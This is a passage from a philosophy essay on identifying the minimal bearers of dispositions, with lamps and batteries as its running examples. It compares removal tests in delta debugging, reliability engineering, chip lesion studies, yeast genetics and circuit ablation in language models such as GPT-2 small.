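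One good reason to prefer "no removable part" as the definition is that Barack and Jaegle's first two conditions already require it. Another is that whether a system meets it depends only on that system, while whether a system has the fewest parts depends on what else is around. Under the fewest-parts definition, the weak cells with their wire and socket would not be minimal if there were a strong battery nearby, even one they don't use, and would become minimal when someone took the battery away. The number of parts also depends on how we list them. If the strong battery contains two 1.5-volt cells in one case, we can count it as one part or as several.

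Counting parts doesn't always pick out a single system. The lamp with two equal batteries, for example, has two minimal bearers of three parts each. Establishing that a system has the fewest parts is also hard. Zeller calls such a system a *global minimum* and considers it almost impossible to compute in practice, because someone with only the test to go on would have to try every subset.

### The lamp with a pebble

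A lamp with a pebble taped to it isn't a minimal bearer, because the disposition remains when the pebble is removed. But the lamp with the pebble lights any bulb screwed into it, so the corresponding conditional is true of it. It also satisfies Lewis's analysis, because it has an intrinsic property, containing a working circuit, that together with the stimulus would cause the bulb to light. So it is reasonable to ask why the disposition doesn't belong to the lamp with the pebble.

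The best reply is that the lamp with the pebble does have the disposition but isn't a minimal bearer of it. We say that a torch can light up even though it doesn't need the clip on its case to do so, and that a man can play chess even though he doesn't need his toes to play. If only minimal bearers had dispositions, most ordinary things would lose most of theirs. A large window pane, for example, would not be fragile, since half of it would be fragile too.

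Barack and Jaegle sometimes write as if their conditions identify the one system that has a disposition, which is too strong. The removal test is better suited to their original question of when a whole acquires a new disposition. The lamp acquires the disposition to light a bulb when someone joins its parts, but the pane doesn't acquire fragility when its two halves are joined, because each half is already fragile.

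For a monotone property and a finite list of parts, a system has the disposition exactly when it contains at least one minimal bearer. Rausand uses the equivalent fact about machines, that one can write any structure function of the usual kind as minimal path sets in parallel. The lamp with the pebble has the disposition because it contains the ordinary lamp.

Neuroscientists who look for the part of the brain responsible for an experience face the same difficulty. Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, points out that if a neural correlate of pain only had to be sufficient for pain, the whole brain would qualify, and so would any correlate combined with a neighbouring system that does nothing for pain. Because researchers want to know which processes matter, Chalmers requires a *minimal* sufficient system, one with no proper part that is itself sufficient. Fink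 (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, says this became the widely accepted definition but finds it unsatisfactory.

An idle part is different from a spare one. Rausand calls a component *irrelevant* if its state makes no difference to whether the system works, whatever the states of the other components. The pebble is irrelevant, but battery A in the two-battery lamp is relevant because it matters when B is flat. Engineers often restrict their theorems to *coherent* systems. The course text *Reliability Block Diagram (RDB)* defines a system as coherent if every component is relevant and repairing a component never makes the system fail. The two-battery lamp is coherent, but adding either the pebble or a pair of sprung strips makes it incoherent.

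Whether a part is idle also depends on how exactly we state the response, and a stricter description can leave fewer parts that we can remove. If the lamp has to light bulbs and also stay put on a sloping table, the pebble may be necessary as ballast. Zeller measured a similar effect after feeding random characters to several Unix programs until they crashed. When any crash counted as success, the tool could reduce the input for one program, FLEX, to 2,121 characters. When Zeller required the crash to happen at the same place in the program, with the same chain of functions active, 6,749 characters remained. He notes that if we demanded the complete original behaviour, we could remove almost nothing.

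### A battery less one atom

If the battery is listed atom by atom, the lamp fails the test, as it does when the wire is listed centimetre by centimetre, because a battery with one atom removed still drives a current. It would probably still do so after losing a great many more. Someone who kept removing atoms from the battery, and did the same with the wire and the socket, would end up with a scrap of each that together could only just light a bulb. Removing the atoms in a different order would leave different scraps, so there would be a vast number of minimal bearers, none of which anyone has a name for.

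This resembles the problem of the many. Sider (2001), in *Maximality and Intrinsic Properties*, discusses Peter Unger's version of it. It is unclear exactly which tiny bits of matter at the edge of a house belong to it, so many slightly different objects qualify equally well as the house, even though the owner has only one.

Sider writes about *maximal* properties. A property is maximal if, roughly, large parts of a thing that has it don't have it themselves. Being a house is maximal. Sider uses the name House-minus for all of a house except one window. House-minus isn't a house, because if such large parts counted as houses, the owner would have thousands of them. But if the window had never existed, House-minus would have been a house. Being a house is therefore extrinsic, since it depends partly on what is attached to the thing. Sider calls House-minus a house*, meaning that it has everything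 it takes *intrinsically* to be a house.

A defender of the ordinary battery could use this to say that a battery less one atom isn't a battery, because it is part of one. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the removal test is about what lights bulbs. House-minus keeps out the rain on three and a half sides whether or not it counts as a house. Similarly, the battery less one atom can drive a current, so the disposition is more like being a house* than being a house.

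It would also be a mistake to declare the disposition to light bulbs maximal, so that large parts of anything that lights bulbs lack the disposition simply because they are parts of it. In the example of the lamp with the pebble, the lamp alone would no longer count as lighting bulbs, so the pebble would no longer make the larger system fail the removal test. We can't use maximality to fix the test, because maximality picks out the largest candidate and the test is meant to pick out the smallest.

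Appealing to maximality is more tempting when it seems that there must be exactly one bearer. In *Maximality and Consciousness*, Merricks considers a person sitting in a chair and the object made up of all that person's atoms but one. He argues that if being conscious depended only on a thing's microscopic parts and their arrangement, both would be conscious, and so would many others like them. But only one conscious being is in the chair. Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, replies that consciousness is maximal, so the smaller object isn't conscious. There is much less pressure to find exactly one bearer with a battery, since the battery and the battery minus one atom can both drive one and the same current.

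Sider reports that Lewis responded to the problem of the many by suggesting that we count many overlapping objects as one because they share nearly all their parts and so are *almost* one. This is a sensible way to treat two lamps that differ by an atom. Sider objects that House-minus doesn't seem to be a house even when we aren't counting anything. That may be a problem for houses, but we have no similar intuition that a battery less one atom can't drive a current.

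Lewis's suggestion is less useful for the scraps left at the end of the process, because two of them might come from opposite ends of the battery and share very little. Dividing the lamp more finely changes how much of each part it needs, but any collection of its atoms that lights bulbs must still include some from the battery, some from the wire and some from the socket. If atoms from the battery and the wire were enough, then by monotonicity the whole battery and the whole wire would be enough too, and they aren't. The same argument works for the other pairs.

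People can start by removing large parts, then divide what remains into smaller parts only if they need to. Zeller did this with an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when printed. Deleting whole lines left one line, which created a selection menu and still caused the crash. Deleting characters from that line showed that the menu's name and size were irrelevant, which narrowed the result further to the bare tag that creates a menu.

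### More than one minimal bearer, or none

The lamp with two batteries has two minimal bearers however coarsely we list its parts, and they differ in which battery they include. The removal test therefore doesn't identify a single system that has the disposition in this case. The web page in Zeller's study contained several menus, but the tool returned only one. Zeller suggested running the tool again on the rest of the page to find other independent causes.

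It can even happen that no part belongs to every minimal bearer. Suppose that three people are standing by a piano and that any two of them can lift it, but none can do so alone. Rausand calls this a 2-out-of-3 structure, with the structure function

*φ = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃.*

Each of the three pairs is a minimal bearer. All three people are relevant, but nobody is indispensable.

One reply is to accept that there can be several minimal bearers, as Chalmers does for neural correlates. If two brain systems are each sufficient for pain, both are correlates of pain, and only research can tell us whether there is one or more than one. This seems right for the lamp too. A complete answer would list all the minimal bearers, and anyone who finds just one should call it *a* minimal bearer.

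Chalmers is less comfortable with redundancy inside a single brain area. If many cells in a visual area carry the same information, small groups of them may each be sufficient for the experience, and the area as a whole then isn't minimal. He proposes counting the union of such groups as the neural correlate when their states are wholly correlated. If the correlation could be broken, he argues, at least some of the groups would stop matching the experience, because two groups that represented different things couldn't both match what the person sees.

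This repair doesn't work for the batteries. A can go flat while B stays charged, so their states aren't wholly correlated. But the lamp still has two minimal bearers when both are charged, because a flat battery doesn't compete with a charged one the way one visual content competes with another. Combining the two minimal bearers would usefully identify all the relevant parts of the lamp, but the combination would still have a removable part.

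A better approach is to look for a further disposition that only the four-part lamp has. It is disposed to light a bulb even after someone disconnects either one of its batteries. The lamp with only A lacks this disposition because it goes dark if someone disconnects A, and the same is true of the lamp with only B and its battery. The four-part lamp is therefore a minimal bearer of this more demanding disposition. Similarly, the three people together are disposed to lift the piano even if any one of them stays at home, but no pair has this disposition. Removing a redundant part therefore preserves the simpler disposition but eliminates the more reliable one.

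If the whole has a disposition and the list of parts is finite, the disposition has at least one minimal bearer. Among the subsystems that have it, counting the whole, at least one has the fewest parts, and no smaller subsystem within that one has the disposition. This argument doesn't assume monotonicity, so it also covers lamps with sprung strips.

If a system has infinitely many parts, there may be no smallest system that has the disposition. An endless row of cells might have a disposition that requires infinitely many of them, no matter which. Removing one cell still leaves infinitely many, so every system that has the disposition contains a smaller one that also has it. Similarly, if copper were perfectly continuous and a copper wire could conduct at any thickness, there would be no thinnest wire that conducts. Real copper consists of atoms, so a real wire can't be made thinner indefinitely.

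## When removing parts gives the wrong answer

Barack and Jaegle could work out each conclusion about the lamp from common knowledge of how lamps work. Removal tests are more useful on systems that are less well understood, but a misleading result is harder to notice in those systems. The best evidence about the tests' reliability comes from systems where researchers can check the answer, either because people designed the system or because an experimenter can remove parts in many combinations.

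Removing a part can make it look less important than it is, usually because something else takes over its function. It can also make the part look more important or more specialised than it is, for example because the removal damages other parts too.

### Transistors that seemed to belong to one game

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check the methods' results against how it actually works. They used a simulation of 3,510 of the chip's transistors, based on a wiring diagram that other researchers had traced from microscope photographs.

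One of these methods is the lesion study, which investigates what part of a brain does by seeing what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and tried to start three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a game as lost if the chip failed to draw its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, 186 stopped exactly one, and 1,565 made no difference. (These figures add up to 3,511, so one of them is presumably off by one.)

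The transistors make up simple devices, such as circuits that add binary digits, which any program might use. A transistor that mattered to only one of three games might well matter to a fourth. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors and others are Space Invaders transistors.

Removing a part can correctly show that the whole needs it without showing what the part itself does. If Donkey Kong won't start without a certain transistor, the chip as built needs that transistor to start the game, but we can't infer that starting the game is the transistor's own disposition. A battery-powered lamp needs its battery to light its bulb, but the battery's own disposition is to drive a current, which it could also do in a doorbell. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the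 chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

A separate problem is that they disabled each transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. This is more like jamming a switch in the "on" position than removing it. A jammed switch can connect wires that should be separate and so stop other parts from working, even if the system could do without the switch. Some of the 1,560 transistors may therefore look necessary only because leaving them on disrupted other parts.

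The 1,565 transistors whose removal made no difference may still be needed, since the test ended when the first frame appeared. A transistor needed only when the player fires a shot would have seemed unnecessary.

### Genes that yeast can lose singly but not in pairs

Geneticists have deleted nearly all the genes of baker's yeast, one per strain. According to *Fault Tolerance in Protein Interaction Networks*, only about 18% of the genes are essential, meaning that yeast missing any one of them can't survive even in a rich medium. Yeast can survive the loss of any one of the other genes, but certainly not the loss of all of them at once, so removing genes one at a time can't show whether yeast needs them as a group.

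Genes can seem dispensable for several reasons. A gene for digesting one nutrient makes no difference when other nutrients are plentiful. The test is then right about growth in a rich medium, and misleads only if the result is taken to apply to growth anywhere. Other genes have a duplicate that does the same job. *Fault Tolerance* gives one estimate that duplicates account for at least a quarter of the harmless deletions. In other cases, the cell can reach the same result through a different chain of reactions. Either kind of backup makes the deleted gene look less important than it is.

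Geneticists delete genes in pairs to find backup genes. Two mutations are *synthetically lethal* if yeast survives either one alone but not both together. One database listed 9,376 such interactions among 2,348 genes by August 2007, according to *Mapping Genetically Compensatory Pathways from Synthetic Lethal Interactions in Yeast*.

*Conserved rules govern genetic interaction degree across species* describes a later survey of about 5.4 million gene pairs, which found more than 100,000 interactions, or about 2%. Not all of these are lethal, because the survey also counted pairs whose joint loss was somewhat worse or better than one would expect from the single losses. For example, if yeast grows at 80% of its normal rate without one gene and at 90% without another, one might expect 72% without both. A much lower figure suggests that each gene had been partly making up for the loss of the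 other.

A lethal pair of genes is a minimal cut set with two members, like the two batteries in parallel, but this doesn't prove that either gene can do the other's job. *Commensurate distances and similar motifs in genetic congruence and protein interaction networks* explains that the two genes may work in parallel pathways or in the same essential process. Suppose a basin has two plugholes and a tap that runs fast enough to make up for one leak but not two. The basin fills if either plug is missing but not if both are. These are the same removal results as for the batteries, even though neither plug can block the other's hole.

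Deleting genes in pairs can also miss spares. The usual screen crosses a strain that lacks one gene with strains that lack others, and relies on chromosomes swapping segments to bring the two deletions together. This rarely happens between close neighbours on the same chromosome, so the screen has missed many such pairs, according to *Systematic approach for assessing whether undeletable chromosomal regions in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. Pairwise deletion also fails when any one of three genes can do the job, because removing two still leaves the third. Testing for this is a much larger task, since yeast's roughly 6,000 genes form about 18 million pairs but 36 billion triples.

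### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

A language model predicts the next word of a text. To learn how it does this, researchers often look for a *circuit*, a subset of the model's components that produces some behaviour. They test a proposed circuit by switching off all the other components.

An early and influential example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. It has 144 *attention heads*, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. The task was to supply the missing last word in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper measured success by a margin, the right name's score minus the wrong name's. The margin averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher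 99.3% of the time.

Researchers found a circuit of 26 attention heads that seems to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one left. Three "name mover" heads carry out the last step by copying the remaining name to the output.

When Wang and colleagues switched off all three of the model's name movers, the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads were now supplying the name, and the researchers called the eight strongest of these "backup name movers". They found a similar pattern in the blocks of artificial neurons that follow the attention heads in each layer. The model still did well when they switched off any single block except the first, but it couldn't do the task at all when they switched off every block after the first.

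Because of these results, Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average margin when only the named components are running.

- *Faithfulness*: C does about as well as M, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- *Completeness*: C and M stay similar when they lose the same parts, so for every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.
- *Minimality*: every component v of C matters in some situation, so there is some K, not containing v, for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

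In the two-battery lamp, the smaller circuit made of battery A, the wire and the socket is faithful because it lights bulbs as well as the whole lamp does. But it isn't complete, because if we remove A, the smaller circuit goes dark while the whole lamp stays lit. A complete circuit must also include battery B.

The circuit with both batteries also counts as minimal on this definition, since each battery matters when the other is missing. So "minimal" here is close to what Rausand calls having no irrelevant components, and is weaker than being a minimal bearer. The three criteria are meant to identify all the parts a model can draw on, including the spares, which a minimal bearer leaves out.

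The 26-head circuit achieved 87% of the model's margin, and each head passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1%. The circuit did less well on completeness. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups with the same function, revealed no problem, but a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal made the circuit's margin differ from the model's by as much as 3.09, which is 87% of the original margin. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backups. Its margin was closer to the model's, within 0.1, so someone who tested only for faithfulness would have preferred it to the 26-head circuit, even though it was easier to show that it was incomplete.

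Two other heads in the model push it away from the right name, so switching them off raises the margin. The model's success is therefore not monotone in its heads, meaning that having more of them doesn't always help. Testing only single removals can then give the wrong answer even when there are no backups.

### Spare parts or released brakes

Backup heads are hard to find in advance. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component to any test that examines components one by one in the intact model. They therefore measure how much damage removing a component does, first with the main heads present and then without them. Components whose removal does much more damage the second time are probably backups.

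In a test on the name movers in GPT-2 small, removing the three main heads reduced the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them along with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Given a known backup and a random other head, the method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time. The best method tested that examines only the intact model did so about two-thirds of the time. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the first method's figure to about 40%, so it isn't just detecting that the model is damaged.

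The comparison rests on an *interaction* between parts. If d is the damage from a removal, the interaction of two parts is

*I(A, B) = d(A and B) − d(A) − d(B).*

For the two batteries, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, because the lamp goes dark only when both are missing. For the wire and the socket, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because removing the second has no further effect. A positive interaction suggests that each part can substitute for the other, while a negative one suggests that each is useless without the other.

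*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that "backup" components are usually not idle until another component fails. The researchers studied four language models judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two small units accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these units, the researchers changed their signal gradually, on a scale λ from +1 (normal) through 0 (neutral between true and false) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict.

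A spare that switches on only after a failure should do nothing for a while and then start to contribute. Ahmad and colleagues found something closer to a straight line,

*E(λ) = own + γλ,*

where E is the later unit's contribution, "own" is a constant and γ is the slope. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and for 52 of these the slope was negative. The researchers call these 52 counterweights. In the intact model they tend to push against the verdict, and they push less as the main signal weakens. It is as if someone were holding a door against two people and eased off when one of them left. The door would move more easily than expected, but nobody would have stepped in to help.

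Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. But their main evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, and the line holds only for signals between the normal one and its opposite. They also acknowledge that some other smooth curve might fit. Both things probably happen. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads, one after another, from a model called Pythia-410M. The backups contributed more as heads were removed, while the heads that had been suppressing the answer gradually stopped doing so.

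This dispute matters less for finding the disposition's bearer than for describing what each part does. Removing the name movers doesn't change the strengths of the model's connections, so the rest of GPT-2 small was already disposed to answer "Mary" without them, whether the backups switched on or the counterweights eased off. But in both cases, the drop in the margin understates the name movers' importance in the intact model.

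Removing a part can give the wrong answer if the remaining parts can learn. Jonas and Kording mention that other regions of a brain can take over from a damaged one. If a patient loses the ability to speak after an injury and regains it after months of practice, the rest of the brain has acquired the disposition to speak, but it may not have had that disposition before the injury. A test soon after the injury is a better guide to what the rest of the brain could do beforehand, although the shock of the injury may then make the lost region look more important than it was.

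### Several circuits that pass the same test

The two-battery lamp has two minimal bearers, and neural networks can have many more. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, with two inner layers of three neurons each, computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. Many different circuits within it computed this function without error. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that we should expect the same in large models. A large network has so many possible circuits that some with little in common will produce almost the same output, and a small difference in output doesn't change the model's answer if that answer leads the alternatives by a comfortable margin.

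Yavuz's experiments on larger models need more careful reading. The AI company Goodfire had reported that removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) asks how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary. Yavuz used three models smaller than Goodfire's and questions of the same kind, and chose 12 neurons for each question. For each of the 4,096 possible combinations of those neurons, Yavuz replaced their normal values with the values they take when the model is asked an easier question whose answer is "Simba".

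For the *Lion King* question, the smallest groups that changed the preferred answer had 4, 8 and 7 neurons in the three models. The researcher also looked for pairs of groups that shared no neurons but could each change the answer. Among the questions where all 12 neurons together changed the answer, the researcher found such pairs for 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8.

Yavuz shows that one can often disrupt an answer at several places, but this isn't more evidence of spare parts. A group that changes the answer when someone disturbs it is more like a cut set than a path set. The ordinary lamp has three cut sets with nothing in common (the battery, the wire and the socket) because it has no spares. The circuits found by Méloux and colleagues are better evidence of several minimal bearers, because each did the whole task.

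Circuits for different tasks can also be nearly the same. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks. With one method of finding circuits in the Gemma-2 models, at least 62% of the components in either of any two tasks' circuits were in both. The circuits for logic problems and for indirect objects were identical. The overlap was far smaller when the researchers looked at single neurons. So a component in the indirect-object circuit needn't be specific to indirect objects, just as a transistor needed to run Donkey Kong isn't specific to that game.

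Some algorithms can guarantee that a circuit has no removable parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality. A *quasi-minimal* circuit, the weakest grade, has at least one component whose removal breaks it. A *locally minimal* circuit, like Zeller's 1-minimal inputs, breaks if any single component is removed. *Subset-minimal* circuits correspond to minimal bearers, and *cardinally minimal* circuits have the fewest components.

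Their example is a network that outputs 1 when an odd number of its components are on. Component 1 copies the second input, which is the correct output. Components 2 and 3 both copy the first input, so they cancel out. A circuit of all three works but fails if any one is removed, even though component 1 would work alone. Like the two sprung strips in the lamp, components 2 and 3 are each needed only to cancel the other.

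Hadad and colleagues avoid this by using a stricter test. A circuit passes only if it matches the whole network for every input in a certain range and every combination of values that the components outside the circuit might take. Under suitable mathematical conditions, adding a component can't make a passing circuit fail, because the test already covers every value that component might take. Passing the test is therefore a monotone property, so removing components one by one ends in a subset-minimal circuit.

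Testing too few inputs can make it look as if necessary parts can be removed. In experiments on a standard collection of small photographs, the usual method of trying a few sample inputs took a fraction of a second and gave circuits with about 16 components. Only 46.5% of these circuits still matched the network for all slight changes to the input. Circuits guaranteed to match it across the whole range of inputs had about 19 components and took about 50 minutes each. The networks were small image classifiers, and such guarantees are not yet practical for the largest models.

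### Deleting a part or replacing it

Taking the battery out of a lamp leaves an empty space. A language model has no exact equivalent, because a head's output is a list of numbers that the model adds to a running total. Researchers can set these numbers to zero, but zero is just another value, and later components may depend on receiving values close to the usual ones.

In another of Yavuz's experiments, a small model answered questions about capital cities, with two options for each. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut its margin by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the chosen neurons the values they had for other questions changed almost nothing, because those values hardly varied between questions. The model depended on a nearly constant signal, and there was no sign that this signal carried information about capitals.

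A fuse in a lamp is similar. If someone removes the fuse, the lamp goes dark, but it lights again if a piece of plain wire takes the fuse's place. Both results are correct, because the lamp needs a complete circuit but doesn't need a fuse to complete it. Removing the fuse and leaving the gap is the way to test whether the remaining parts can light the bulb by themselves, since the wire is a new part that carries current as the fuse did. Replacing a part is a better way to test whether it contributes something specific to the task. People who test AI systems can likewise replace the software around a model instead of removing it.

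Deleting parts of a language model tends to make them look more important than they are. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that circuits needed more components to perform well when all components outside them were set to zero than when they were set to their average values. The average is a more neutral replacement because it keeps the constant part of a component's value and removes only the variation.

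But the average has to come from suitable examples. Wang and colleagues took theirs from sentences with three different names. If they had used sentences in which one name occurs twice, the average would still have carried the information that a name was repeated. The model needs that information for the task, so a part that supplies it could have looked unimportant when the average replaced its output.

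*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component's output with whichever constant does the least damage. This removes any harm from a badly chosen replacement, and no other replacement that ignores the input does less damage on average. The examples still have to vary enough, because if the right answer were always "Mary", the best constant might be one that makes the model output "Mary".

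### Removing parts together and building up from nothing

Removing several parts at once is the obvious way to deal with spare parts, but there are usually far too many combinations to try, so it helps to have some idea of where the spares are. Biologists can start with duplicate genes, and Gong and colleagues start with a known circuit and look for whatever becomes important when they remove it.

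Another approach is to remove everything outside a proposed circuit and, separately, remove the circuit itself. *Query Circuits* (2025) treats the first as a test of whether the circuit is sufficient and the second as a test of whether it is necessary. The second test would expose a complete spare, such as another lamp hidden in the same case, but not a spare battery. If we remove battery A, the wire and the socket from the two-battery lamp, the remaining battery B lights nothing. This shows that the lamp needs something in the group we removed, but not that it needs A.

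One can also start with no parts and add them, testing the smallest sets first. For the two-battery lamp, this finds both minimal bearers, and it doesn't assume that adding parts never removes the disposition. But the number of tests roughly doubles with each additional part.

Removing parts one at a time can miss parts that adding them one at a time would reveal, and vice versa. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes circuits in terms of logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, while an OR gate needs only one. Removing one input stops an AND gate but not an OR gate, so removal methods miss some of the inputs to OR gates. If all the inputs start out missing, restoring one is enough for an OR gate but not for an AND gate. It is therefore worth testing in both directions.

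Hadad and colleagues use cut sets as a shortcut for monotone properties. Every working circuit must include at least one member of each cut set, because otherwise it would still work after that cut set was removed. The smallest collection of parts that includes a member of every cut set is a working circuit with the fewest possible parts. The two-battery lamp has the minimal cut sets {wire}, {socket} and {A, B}, so its smallest working circuit is the wire, the socket and either battery. The method is quick when the cut sets are small, but finding the smallest such collection can be very hard in large systems.

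### Dividing the credit

The tests so far determine whether a system can do something at all. Sometimes people want to know how much each part contributes, particularly when performance comes in degrees, as a language model's margin does. The loss in performance from removing each part is a poor measure of this. In the two-battery lamp, removing the wire or the socket puts out the light, while removing either battery alone has no effect. The losses add up to twice the lamp's performance, and none of that total is attributed to the batteries.

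The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a better way of sharing credit in 1953, for people who gain something by cooperating. Imagine adding the parts one at a time in a random order, and credit each part with whatever improvement it makes when it arrives. A part's *Shapley value* is its average credit over all possible orders. If v(S) is the performance of a set of parts S, and there are n parts in all, the Shapley value of part i is

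*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],*

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in S arrive before i.

The four parts of the two-battery lamp can be added in 4! = 24 orders. In each order, exactly one part completes a working lamp and gets all the credit.

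| Part | When it completes the lamp | Orders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire | It comes last (6 orders), or third after the socket and one battery (4 orders) | 10 | 5/12 |
| Socket | It comes last (6 orders), or third after the wire and one battery (4 orders) | 10 | 5/12 |
| Battery A | It comes third, after the wire and the socket and before battery B | 2 | 1/12 |
| Battery B | It comes third, after the wire and the socket and before battery A | 2 | 1/12 |

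The shares add up to 1, interchangeable parts get equal shares, and a pebble taped to the lamp would get nothing.

Shapley values work the same way when success is a matter of degree. Suppose a model scores 10 with its main heads and its backups, 9 with only the main heads, 8 with only the backups and 0 with neither. Removing the main heads lowers the score by 2 and removing the backups lowers it by 1, which leaves 7 points unexplained. The main heads raise the score by 9 if they are added first and by 2 if they are added second, so their Shapley value is the average, 5.5. The backups raise it by 8 or 1, so theirs is 4.5. A component that usually lowers the score, like a head that makes the right answer less likely, can have a negative Shapley value.

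Calculating the shares exactly requires measuring how every subset of components performs. This is feasible for 12 neurons but not for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, so researchers would have to estimate those shares from a sample of orderings of the components. Errors in the tests also carry over to the shares. If setting a component to zero disrupts other parts of the network, making the component look too important, its share will be too large.

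Even accurate shares don't identify which system has the disposition. If three people are equally strong, then by symmetry each person's share in lifting a piano is one-third, whether the piano can be lifted by any one of them, requires any two, or requires all three. But each person alone is a minimal bearer of the disposition to lift the first piano, each pair is a minimal bearer for the second, and only the whole group is one for the third. Calculating the shares averages away the information that distinguishes these cases.

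The two-battery lamp shows the same thing. All four parts have a positive share, but the four together aren't a minimal bearer, since the lamp works with only one battery. We can't fix this by ignoring parts with small shares, because that would exclude both batteries, and the lamp needs one to work.

The shares also depend on how we list the parts. If we count the lead to the socket and the lead back as two parts, each battery's share falls to 1/20, and the socket and the two leads get 3/10 each. The wire's total share rises from 5/12 to 3/5, although the lamp itself hasn't changed.

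## Finks, and whether a system can block its own disposition

If someone accidentally dropped a metal strip across the terminals of a lamp's battery, we would say that the lamp can still light bulbs but the strip is stopping it. If the manufacturer soldered the strip there, making it part of the lamp, it seems more accurate to say that the lamp can't light bulbs. Barack and Jaegle build this difference into their third condition. It requires that some change could stop the system's disposition from showing, and it rules out autofinks, which are systems that themselves block a disposition they supposedly have.

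Barack and Jaegle use "fink" for anything that prevents a disposition from showing, so their finks include masks. Other philosophers also often discuss finks and masks together as "interferers".

### The proof that autofinks are impossible

Let S be a system with a disposition, D, to give response R to stimulus C, and let S₀ be a fink for S. Barack and Jaegle argue that S and S₀ can't be the same system:

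1. S has D, so S would give R if it underwent C.
2. S₀ is a fink for S, so some part p of S₀ (possibly all of it) prevents D from showing.
3. Suppose that S and S₀ are the same system.
4. Then p is part of S.
5. S therefore wouldn't give R if it underwent C, so S doesn't have D.
6. This contradicts step 1, so S and S₀ are different systems.

They use the proof as a test. If a system seems to block its own disposition, either it lacks the disposition or the disposition belongs to another system. The proof doesn't determine which, so they choose whichever explains the case better.

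Suppose the lamp's battery and socket were disposed to light bulbs without the wire. Someone screws in a bulb and it stays dark, so the battery and socket would have to be an autofink, which is impossible. The best explanation is that they never had that disposition.

The battery and the socket don't seem to block anything, since they only lack a wire. Barack and Jaegle reply that some finks act, while others prevent a response merely by being the case. For example, someone disposed to stay awake after coffee may still pass out from a lack of oxygen, even though a lack of oxygen can't act. But if a missing part can count as a fink, then anything that fails to do something contains a fink for doing it. A rock that doesn't return a serve would contain a fink for playing tennis. "Autofink" then just means a thing that supposedly has a disposition but doesn't show it.

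### Counterfactual and counteractual readings

Step 1 relies on the premise that a disposition implies a true conditional, which Martin's finked wire seems to refute. Step 5 also doesn't depend on p being inside S. If we accept the premise without restriction, then S lacks the disposition whenever anything prevents the response. That would mean there are no finks of any kind, which contradicts the first half of the third condition. Barack and Jaegle need a reason to disregard finks outside the system but not those inside it.

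They look for one in the semantics of conditionals. The sentence "If water were to fall from the sky, the stuff that falls would contain two hydrogen atoms" has two readings. On a *counterfactual* reading, "water" keeps its actual referent, H₂O, and we ask what H₂O would be like if it were falling, so the sentence is true. On a *counteractual* reading, we treat some other possible world as the actual one, and "water" refers to whatever counts as water there. If that is a different chemical, XYZ, which contains no hydrogen, the sentence is false.

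Barack and Jaegle say that a disposition implies a conditional only when the conditional is read counterfactually. "If something struck the glass, it would break" is true of the glass in our kitchens. An objector can make it false only by imagining glass made of something else. Glass made of "unbreakabilium" wouldn't break, but it wouldn't be disposed to break either, so it isn't a counterexample. The objector needs "superunbreakabilium", which is disposed to break when struck, but only while nothing strikes it. Using that material as a counterexample requires changing what "glass" refers to, which Barack and Jaegle say we may refuse to do. They treat Martin's wire the same way, on the grounds that actual wires don't fink.

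Some actual wires do go dead when touched. A residual-current device, the safety switch in many fuse boxes, cuts off the supply within a fraction of a second when current leaks through someone's body. If the switch is fast enough, "this wire would electrocute anyone who touched it" is false of a live wire, and every word in the sentence has its ordinary referent. The two readings differ over what words refer to, but everyone who argues about Martin's wire agrees about that.

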